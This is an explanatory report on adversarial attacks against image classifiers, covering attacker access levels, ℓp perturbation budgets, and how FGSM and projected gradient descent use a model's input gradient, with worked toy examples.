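# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks under ℓp perturbation budgets: what each needs from the victim model

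## What is an adversarial example, and what can an attacker know about the model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-studied case, the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, which names the object in a picture. The altered photograph usually looks the same to a person as the original. Spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness, but most measurements come from images.

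How an attacker finds the alteration depends on their access to the model. One attacker has a copy of the model and can read every parameter. Another can only submit images and see the model's answers, and a third has no access to the model before the attack. Researchers call these situations "white-box" or "black-box", but they disagree about what "black-box" covers.

### The classifier and its input gradient

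A classifier receives an image as a list x of numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour image. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 268,203 inputs for Inception-v3, a network that many attack papers use.

The usual notation for the rest follows Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The network turns x into one raw number per class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on. A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

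pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The predicted label, C(x), is the class with the largest probability. "Scores" loosely means either the logits or the probabilities.

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the model's error on an image x, where θ is the model's weights and y is the true class. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many images, while an attacker changes only the image, to raise the loss.

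The attacker can choose that change using the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which holds one derivative for each number in x. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased a little, so brightening a pixel raises the loss where the derivative is positive, and darkening it raises the loss where the derivative is negative. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 268,203 derivatives in a single backward pass. It applies the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back to the pixels, using each layer's weights. An attacker without the weights cannot run it, and most of the difference between white-box and black-box attacks is whether the attacker can compute this gradient.

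### What the attacker wants

The classifier under attack is the victim model. The attacker takes a clean image x, which the victim correctly labels y, and adds a perturbation δ:

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and every entry of x' still between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is a measure of the size of δ, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size that the attacker may use.

An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x') is any class other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x') is a particular wrong class t that the attacker chose in advance. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attack has one. Their success rates are therefore not comparable. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on t, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest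 target. Older security papers used "targeted" to describe whether the attacker is after particular inputs or users. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) therefore calls targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted attacks "error-generic", but the machine-learning usage is now standard.

The definition requires the victim to label x correctly because a classifier with 80% accuracy already gets a fifth of its images wrong with δ = 0, and those errors shouldn't count as successful attacks.

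### Who found them first

The idea of an adversarial example is older than deep learning. In 2004, researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Biggio and Roli describe changing the words with the largest absolute weights first, so that the message stays readable. The gradient of a linear filter's score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so this method was already a simple gradient attack.

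Gradient-based attacks can evade nonlinear classifiers, which many people expected to be harder to evade than linear ones. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who built a detector for malicious PDF files, reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear version, which they attributed to the nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence that better attacks would fail. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) describes a better attack, which follows the gradient of the classifier's own decision function downhill while staying within a maximum distance from the original file. It evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it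 to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at the same place independently and gave adversarial examples their name. They had no attacker in mind. They wanted to know what image networks learn, and looked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction, expecting to see the object or its background change visibly. Their problem was to minimise ‖δ‖₂, the Euclidean length of δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t and to pixel values staying in [0, 1]. Since that is hard to solve directly, they replaced it with an easier one, which Carlini and Wagner restate as

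minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + L(θ, x + δ, t), with x + δ in [0, 1]

The loss now refers to the target class, so lowering it moves the image towards t. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is too high, the label doesn't change, and if it is too low, δ is larger than necessary. The search therefore solves the problem for different values of c and, among the resulting images that the network labels t, keeps the one closest to the original. The solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser that keeps each variable within set limits (the "box"), which here are the limits of the legal pixel range.

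Images that AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, had recognised correctly were all classified as ostriches after changes that a viewer could hardly see. Random noise has no comparable effect. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused that network no errors. The direction of δ makes the difference, and the gradient supplies that direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, which some readers had thought was particular to deep networks. Research on spam filters had already given evidence of it in linear classifiers.

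Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ that changes the label, while Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and looked for the input within it that the model would misclassify most confidently. They wanted a confident error because the model's owner can defeat an input that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly. Both formulations led to later attacks.

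### Levels of access

Both 2013 attacks needed the model's weights, which few owners release. Attackers without the weights have widely varying access to the model. The levels below follow the taxonomy in *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which is based on a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, with the white-box case added. Several examples come from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018).

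| Level of access | What the attacker reads | A real situation | Attacks that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Architecture and weights, hence the loss and input gradient for any image | The owner has published the model for download | Gradient attacks: fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini-Wagner |
| Scores for all classes | A number for every class, for each image submitted | The model runs on the attacker's machine inside a secure enclave that hides its weights; or a service has only two classes | Gradient estimation from scores; random search such as the Square Attack |
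| Scores for the top few classes | Numbers for the likeliest classes only | Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, as of 2018 | Partial-information attacks |
| Label only | The predicted class, or a ranked list of labels without numbers | A photo app that tags pictures; a face recogniser that answers "match" or "no match" | Boundary search, such as the Boundary Attack |
| No queries | Nothing from the victim before the attack | A malware author who cannot test files on the detector inside someone else's network | Transfer attacks, which compute δ on another model |

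An attacker at any level can also run the attacks in the rows below it, because they can compute the scores from the weights and the label from the scores.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the realistic black-box setting is label-only access, because deployed systems rarely expose their scores. Suya and colleagues think that services selling predictions over the internet most likely return the top few scores. The two claims are about different products. A self-driving car acts on its classification without reporting scores, whereas a paid labelling service returns confidences because its customers want them. Research has not followed either argument very closely. Among the surveyed attacks, Suya and colleagues found only one designed explicitly for top-few scores.

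The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. A query is one input submitted to the victim together with the output it returns, and queries can cost money. Ilyas and colleagues looked up the price of Clarifai's detector of unsafe images, which returned a full probability for any picture. After the first 2,500 predictions, it cost at least $2.40 per thousand, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400. By contrast, an attacker can query the enclave in the table without limit.

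White-box access is the least common kind in practice, but much of the research is based on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that this is because white-box attacks test a system against the worst-case adversary. Carlini and Wagner add that assuming white-box access gives the attacker less of an advantage than it seems to, since an attacker with only query access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the victim model.

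### Knowledge that does not come from the model

Access is what the attacker can get out of the victim model. An attacker may also know things about the victim from other sources, whatever their level of access. Biggio and Roli list four components an attacker may know: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm (including the architecture) and the trained weights. For example, someone might know that a service uses a certain published architecture trained on a certain public dataset, but have no way to query it.

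Biggio and Roli also doubt that an attacker ever has "zero knowledge" of a model. An attacker who knows that a classifier sorts images of animals also knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its input features are pixels. With malware, the attacker has to know at least what kind of feature the detector uses. For example, if the detector runs each program and monitors its behavior, inserting code that never executes will have no effect.

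Knowledge of the data matters most for transfer attacks, because they rely on another model that has to be trained on some data. Suya and colleagues grade this knowledge by how much the attacker's data overlap with the victim's (not at all, partly, completely) and by whether the attacker has enough to train a useful model. An attacker can also download a model trained on data like the victim's, and so benefit from the similarity without seeing an image. In practice, an attacker can probably gather plenty of roughly similar images from the internet but cannot sample from the victim's private data. Suya and colleagues found no transfer attack designed for an attacker in this position.

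Attackers may also not know the victim's preprocessing, which is how it resizes or crops an image before passing it to the network. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier evaluations had often fed adversarial images straight into the victim or had only resized them to fit. The attacks did less damage once each victim's normal preprocessing was restored. The earlier figures therefore overstated how well the attacks would work outside a laboratory, where an attacker would not know how the victim crops images.

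### What "black-box" means

Papers use "black-box" for different levels of access. For Ilyas and colleagues, it means that the attacker can submit any input and receive the probabilities of all classes; receiving fewer scores, or only labels, is a further restriction on that setting. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the term for transfer attacks, some of them from an independently trained copy of the victim. An attacker who trains such a copy sends no queries but knows the architecture, the training data and the training method. Chen and colleagues, who note that the meaning varies, reserve "black-box" for attackers who can query the model and call the case without queries "no-box". In *The Attack Generator* (2019), a "full" black-box attacker cannot observe the model's output at all, which corresponds to Chen's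 no-box case. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) classes transfer-based, score-based and label-only attacks all as black-box.

"Gray-box" is also used inconsistently. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies it to an attacker who knows the classifier but not the preprocessing. In the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), it can mean that the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, or has similar training data. Under that usage, many of the transfer attacks above would be gray-box. NIST's definition includes an attacker who has the model and its weights but not the training data. This attacker can still run any gradient attack at full strength, because backpropagation computes input gradients without using the training data.

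Brendel and colleagues sensibly name attacks after the information they use, and this report does the same. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the victim's architecture and weights and so compute its input gradients, whatever they know about the training data. All other attacks are black-box, and they get more specific names where the difference matters. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the victim and sees class scores. In a label-only attack, which many papers call "decision-based", the attacker queries the victim and sees only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes δ on a surrogate model, which older papers call a substitute, and applies it to the victim. Some attacks combine these methods. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker queries models hosted by Amazon and Google to train the surrogate.

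The exact name given to an attack affects how readers interpret a result. Mądry and colleagues report that their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, kept an accuracy of 64% under "black box/transfer attacks". That figure measures accuracy against examples transferred from a surrogate very similar to the victim. It does not measure what an attacker who can query the victim could do.

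## What does the perturbation budget allow?

An attack's success depends on how much the attacker may change the image, as well as on their access to the victim model. With no limit, they could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the model's new label would be correct. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change, δ, and a robustness figure means little unless that limit is stated.

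### Adding δ to an image

In the additive model, x' = x + δ, the attacker has to keep δ within the budget and x' within the legal pixel range. A black pixel can only get brighter, so the attacker may not be able to use the whole budget on it.

A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging δ:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]

A minimum-norm attack, such as the one by Szegedy and colleagues, has no ε and looks for the smallest δ that changes the label.

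Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a fixed-budget attack, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack. A fixed-budget attack gives a robust accuracy, the share of test images that the victim still classifies correctly under a stated attack, norm and ε. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends reporting the mean or median distance for minimum-norm attacks instead of the success rate, because any working attack should reach 100% when the perturbation size has no limit. The distances also give the robust accuracy at every ε, since an image whose smallest δ has size 0.02 can be misclassified under any budget of 0.02 or more. With either type, a better attack may find a smaller δ, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured one but not higher.

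The additive model can express any change, because δ can be the difference between any two images of the same size, but it greatly overstates the size of some changes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel, though a person sees nearly the same picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. When they picked the worst combination for each image, a standard network's accuracy fell from 93% to 3%. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two images of this kind. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in each had changed, and some had changed by at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*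 (2022) reports that no image in the CIFAR-10 test set stayed within the ℓp limits after scaling, rotation and shifting. The model also suits malware poorly, because the attacker needs the altered program to keep working, and the size of δ has little to do with that.

Resistance to small pixel changes doesn't carry over to rotation. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that the two kinds of resistance are nearly incompatible in one simple two-class task. A model in this task can protect itself against small pixel changes by relying on one especially informative feature, but then a shift that moves the feature will fool it. Ignoring the feature makes the model resistant to shifts but removes its protection against small pixel changes.

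### Four measures of size

For p of 1 or more, the ℓp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the entries that changed. Doubling δ leaves this count the same, so it isn't a true norm. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels instead of changed entries, so a colour pixel counts once even if all three of its values change.

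A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 coordinates. The table compares a small change to every coordinate with a large change to one.

| Norm | What it measures | Every coordinate changes by 8/255 | One coordinate changes by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of changed coordinates | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of absolute changes | 96.4 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 0.5 |
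| ℓ∞ | Largest change | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and neither is stricter for every perturbation. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 uses the whole ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 norm of that change is more than three times the ℓ2 budget, which allows an even change of only about 2.3/255. Changing a single value by 0.5 just fits the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

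### The best perturbation of a linear score

With a linear model, the attacker's problem has an exact answer. A linear model with two classes computes a score

f(x) = w · x + b

by multiplying each input by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant b. It predicts the positive class if the score is above 0. Adding δ changes the score by exactly w · δ, whatever x is, so the attacker wants to make w · δ as large as possible within the budget.

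Under ℓ∞, the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently between −ε and ε. Coordinate i adds wᵢδᵢ to the score, which is at most ε|wᵢ|, reached when δᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ). The best perturbation is therefore ε sign(w), which raises the score by ε‖w‖₁.

Under ℓ2, w · δ equals ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. This product is largest when δ points along w, so the best choice is εw/‖w‖₂, which changes the score by ε‖w‖₂.

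Under ℓ1, the attacker can change the coordinates by at most ε in total, and each unit of change to coordinate i changes the score by |wᵢ|. The attacker changes the score most, by ε‖w‖∞, by putting the entire perturbation on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

Hölder's inequality covers all three cases:

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Some δ always reaches this bound, so the largest possible change is ε‖w‖_q. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the best δᵢ has the sign of wᵢ and a size proportional to |wᵢ|^(q−1). This perturbation is concentrated on the coordinates with the largest weights when p is near 1 and becomes more even across coordinates as p grows.

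To lower a positive score, the attacker reverses the signs. The label changes once ε‖w‖_q reaches |f(x)|, so the smallest successful perturbation has size

|f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves this formula for every p from 1 to ∞. The formula doesn't account for the requirement that x' be a valid image, so the true minimum is larger if the perturbation would push a pixel outside its valid range. Neural networks aren't linear, but the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the ℓ∞ solution to them, with the input gradient in place of w.

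### A classifier with four pixels

A toy classifier makes the arithmetic easy to check. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5), with b = 0, and the clean image is x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5). The score is

1 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.75 = 0.15

so the classifier predicts the positive class. The attacker has to lower the score by 0.15. The norms of w are ‖w‖₁ = 5, ‖w‖₂ ≈ 2.74 and ‖w‖∞ = 2.

| Norm | Smallest successful δ | Its size |
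|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.03, +0.03, −0.03, +0.03) | 0.15 / 5 = 0.03 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.04, +0.02, −0.01, +0.03) | 0.15 / 2.74 ≈ 0.055 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.075, 0, 0, 0) | 0.15 / 2 = 0.075 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 7/255, about 0.0275, leaves the score at 0.013, so the attack fails. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.0314, the score drops to −0.007 and the attack succeeds. More access or computation would not help at 7/255, because no δ within that budget succeeds.

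### Why many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that the thousands of inputs in a real image are alone enough to make a linear model vulnerable. If n weights have average magnitude m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, and the best ℓ∞ perturbation changes the score by εmn. For fixed ε and m, this change grows in proportion to n. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 0.001 for four inputs, 0.96 for the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10 and 84 for the 268,203 inputs of Inception-v3. Models with more inputs may have smaller weights, in which case the change grows more slowly. In the paper's experiment on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the signs of the weights raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

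Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. Suppose each pixel moves up or down by ε at random. On average the score doesn't change, and its standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂. If the weights all have magnitude m, this is εm√n, compared with εmn for well-chosen signs, so the attacker's advantage is a factor of √n, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 518 for Inception-v3. Even with the toy classifier's four pixels, only one of the 16 ways to move them up or down by 8/255 changes the label.

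Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a similar result for nonlinear classifiers. If the boundary between classes doesn't curve too much near the image, a perturbation in a random direction has to be roughly √n times as long in ℓ2 as the shortest successful one. Their experiments on deep networks agreed with this estimate. They also considered an attacker who can search for the best direction only within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the image, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the minimum, which is much shorter than a random direction requires.

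Franceschi and colleagues extend the comparison between random noise and deliberate attacks to other norms. They also give an exception to the finding that random noise usually needs a larger budget. If a linear classifier uses only one pixel, random ℓ∞ noise needs about the same budget as a deliberate attack, because no other pixels contribute effects that could cancel out.

### How researchers choose ε

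One principled way to choose ε is to base it on the precision of the data. Most image files store each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels separated by steps of 1/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that a classifier shouldn't react to changes too small for the file or the camera to record, which would put ε at about 1/255 or less.

The budgets in common use are larger, on the grounds that people can still recognise the image. Whether this holds depends on the dataset. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Carlini and colleagues note that people can often read the digits under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable.

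Recent measurements suggest that perturbations of 8/255 are hard to see but not invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares attacked and clean images using LPIPS, a learned measure of image difference (lower means more similar). Perturbations of 8/255 scored 0.067 on average, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and some were perceptible on close inspection. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the average LPIPS scores are 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. In a user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who knew to look for perturbations flagged 27.4% of attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

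Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, complain that researchers often pick ε arbitrarily and justify the choice by showing a few examples. They instead chose ε separately for each model, dataset and norm, so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. This is a sensible way to compare the shapes of equally effective perturbations, but it can't measure a model's robustness at a given budget because it fixes the accuracy in advance.

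A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey square, and a classifier can then do no better than guess. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider an attack faulty if the model still appears to beat guessing at ε = 0.5. They give a similar limit for ℓ2 on MNIST, where the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9.

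Results at different budgets aren't comparable. An attack that succeeds more often at 16/255 than another does at 8/255 may do so only because its budget is larger. Using the same ε under two norms doesn't make a comparison fair either. At ε = 0.05, an ℓ∞ attack fools the toy classifier, but no ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack does. Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to claims about defences. If a model's designers claim that it withstands ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack that exceeds that ℓ2 length is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a testable claim, which is 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access.

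### Rounding to 8 bits

Attack algorithms usually treat pixel values as real numbers, but saving the result in an ordinary image file means rounding each value to the nearest of 256 levels. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step and usually has little effect on a classifier because the errors behave like random noise. Franceschi and colleagues found that a standard network gave most of the ImageNet images they tested the same label even after rounding to 3 bits per value.

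Rounding can more easily undo a minimum-norm perturbation because it barely crosses the boundary. The toy classifier's smallest ℓ1 perturbation lowers the first pixel by 0.075, or 19.1 steps. Rounding to 19 steps leaves the score at 0.001 and the attack fails, so the attacker has to use 20. The ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.03 is 7.65 steps. It still works when rounded to 8, but its size is then 8/255.

Rounding can also erase a perturbation entirely. An ℓ1 budget of 4, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by a third of a step, so every value would round back to its original. Rounding does not stop every attack, though. Carlini and Wagner made Inception-v3 misclassify ImageNet images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, the smallest change the format can store.

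### Does ℓp distance measure visual similarity?

The budget is meant to keep x' looking like x. A rotated image can look like the original and still be far from it in every ℓp norm. Sharif and colleagues asked whether images that are close in ℓp can also look different. They recruited 399 people to label small images. Some saw clean images, some saw adversarial examples meant to fool only the classifier, and some saw altered images designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

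| Dataset and size of the change | Clean | Meant to fool the classifier only | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0: under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the most damaging, because a few hand-drawn strokes turned one digit into another while changing about as many pixels as earlier attacks did. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence against current practice, because the ℓ2 budget was 12 times the usual 0.5 and the ℓ∞ budget was about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that fooling people may be impossible at lower budgets.

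Goodfellow (2018) argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that ℓ∞ is better than the other norms at keeping an image in its class. In one pair of MNIST images, a 7 and a 9 are 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, which often leaves a digit readable, has an ℓ2 length of 8.4, so an ℓ2 budget that allows this change would also let the attacker turn the 7 into the 9. In ℓ∞ the two digits are 0.996 apart, almost the maximum, so a budget of 0.3 allows the same change to every pixel without letting the attacker turn the 7 into the 9.

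Attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can differ in how visible their changes are. In a second user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people saw images from four attacks, all with ε = 16, and picked out the half that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others.

ℓ1 attacks also often succeed without large changes to any single coordinate, even though, as the linear case suggests, an ℓ1 budget favours them. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three ℓ1 attacks with an added cap on how far each coordinate could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate, while the largest change in the image fell by about 80%.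 On ImageNet, one attack's median LPIPS score fell by about 68%. The cap had to be applied during the search. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded only 4% of the time when its finished perturbations were clipped, compared with 92% when it searched under the cap. Results varied more on models trained to resist attacks. Against models trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, one of the attacks relied on large changes and lost too much success under every cap.

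Duhme and colleagues question the habit of using only p = 1, 2 or ∞. They attacked nine networks on four datasets with values of p from 1 to 2 and measured how sparse and how smooth the perturbations were. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was usually at p between 1.3 and 1.5. The linear formula helps to explain why intermediate values behave differently. At p = 1.5, the toy classifier's first pixel receives 53% of the total change, compared with 40% under ℓ2 and all of it under ℓ1. They also found that perturbations were less sparse at p = 1 than at slightly higher values, but this is harder to interpret because they used a different algorithm at p = 1. They didn't test the perturbations on human viewers, so the study doesn't establish that perturbations with p near 1.4 are harder to see.

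Replacing ℓp isn't straightforward, because other measures have similar flaws. Sharif and colleagues tried structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and gives 1 for a perfect match. A photograph of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy scored only 0.36. A portrait of Judi Dench scored 0.95 against a version with Daniel Craig's face, but only 0.87 against a noisy copy of itself.

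Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp setting is limited and doesn't match real threats well. They keep it because it is precise enough that anyone can check whether δ is within the budget, and two research groups can test the same claim. They also argue that a model that fails against small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, although robustness to ℓp perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks. The argument is strongest for an attacker who can upload a file and set every pixel, and less certain for one who must put a sticker on a road sign and can't control the pixels a camera records.

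## How do FGSM and PGD use the victim's gradient?

For a linear model, the attacker can determine the best perturbation directly from the weights. For a deep network, the input gradient is a fair substitute for those weights near any one image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes that gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

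### One step

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derives FGSM by replacing the loss near x with its tangent:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make δ · ∇ₓL as large as possible. This is the linear problem from the previous section with the gradient in place of w, and its ℓ∞ solution is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

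FGSM adds ε to each pixel value where the loss's derivative with respect to that value is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. The attacker then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, they compute the loss for the target class t and change each value in the opposite direction. Both versions require one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

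On the toy classifier, the cross-entropy loss for the positive class is log(1 + exp(−f(x))), where f is the score. Its gradient with respect to x is −w / (1 + exp(f(x))). At the clean image, where the score is 0.15, the gradient is −0.46w, or (−0.93, 0.46, −0.23, 0.69). FGSM therefore lowers the first and third pixels by ε = 8/255 and raises the other two by the same amount, which is the best ℓ∞ perturbation from the previous section.

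FGSM is exact here even though the loss is curved. The loss depends on the image only through the score and rises whenever the score falls, so the gradient signs that FGSM uses are the same everywhere. The curvature changes only the size of the increase: the tangent predicts 0.073, and the actual increase is 0.076.

In a deep network, the gradient's signs can change between x and x'. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. While the same units stay on, the logits are an exactly linear function of the image. When a unit switches on or off, the slopes change, and the signs computed at x may be wrong beyond that point.

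Adding one such unit to the toy classifier is enough to defeat FGSM. Suppose the unit adds 4 · max(0, x₂ − 105/255) to the score. The second pixel of the clean image is 102/255, so the unit is off and the gradient at x is the same as before. With a budget of 10/255, FGSM raises that pixel by 10/255. The first 3/255 of the increase lowers the score, as expected from the gradient, but the remaining 7/255 raises the score three times as fast as the first part lowered it. The final score is 0.064 and the attack fails. If FGSM had raised the second pixel by only 3/255, the score would have been −0.019.

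### The first results

FGSM nevertheless worked well against the networks of 2014. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples on MNIST at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.1. That is about three times the usual budget today, but the two aren't directly comparable because the paper's preprocessing put the pixels on a different scale.

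FGSM takes so little computation that it also made training on adversarial examples practical. The paper's training loss averaged the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples, which the training code recomputed as the weights changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. The 17.9% figure comes from testing the network on the same one-step attack it had trained on, so it doesn't show how the network would do against a stronger one.

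### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" takes FGSM's success as evidence that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers choose components such as ReLU because near-linear functions are easy to train. If a network stays close to linear between x and x', thousands of tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear model.

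Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the adding-up argument. More pixels allow a larger change in the score, but they also make the score itself larger, so the ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The change per pixel was roughly the same, so 50 times as many pixels did not make the classifier noticeably more vulnerable.

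They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so an attacker can change the label only by shifting the right half past grey, which a person would also see as a change of class. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. They argue instead that adversarial examples appear when the boundary between classes lies close to the data. This can happen if the boundary tilts along directions in which the training images hardly vary, which it can do while barely reducing accuracy.

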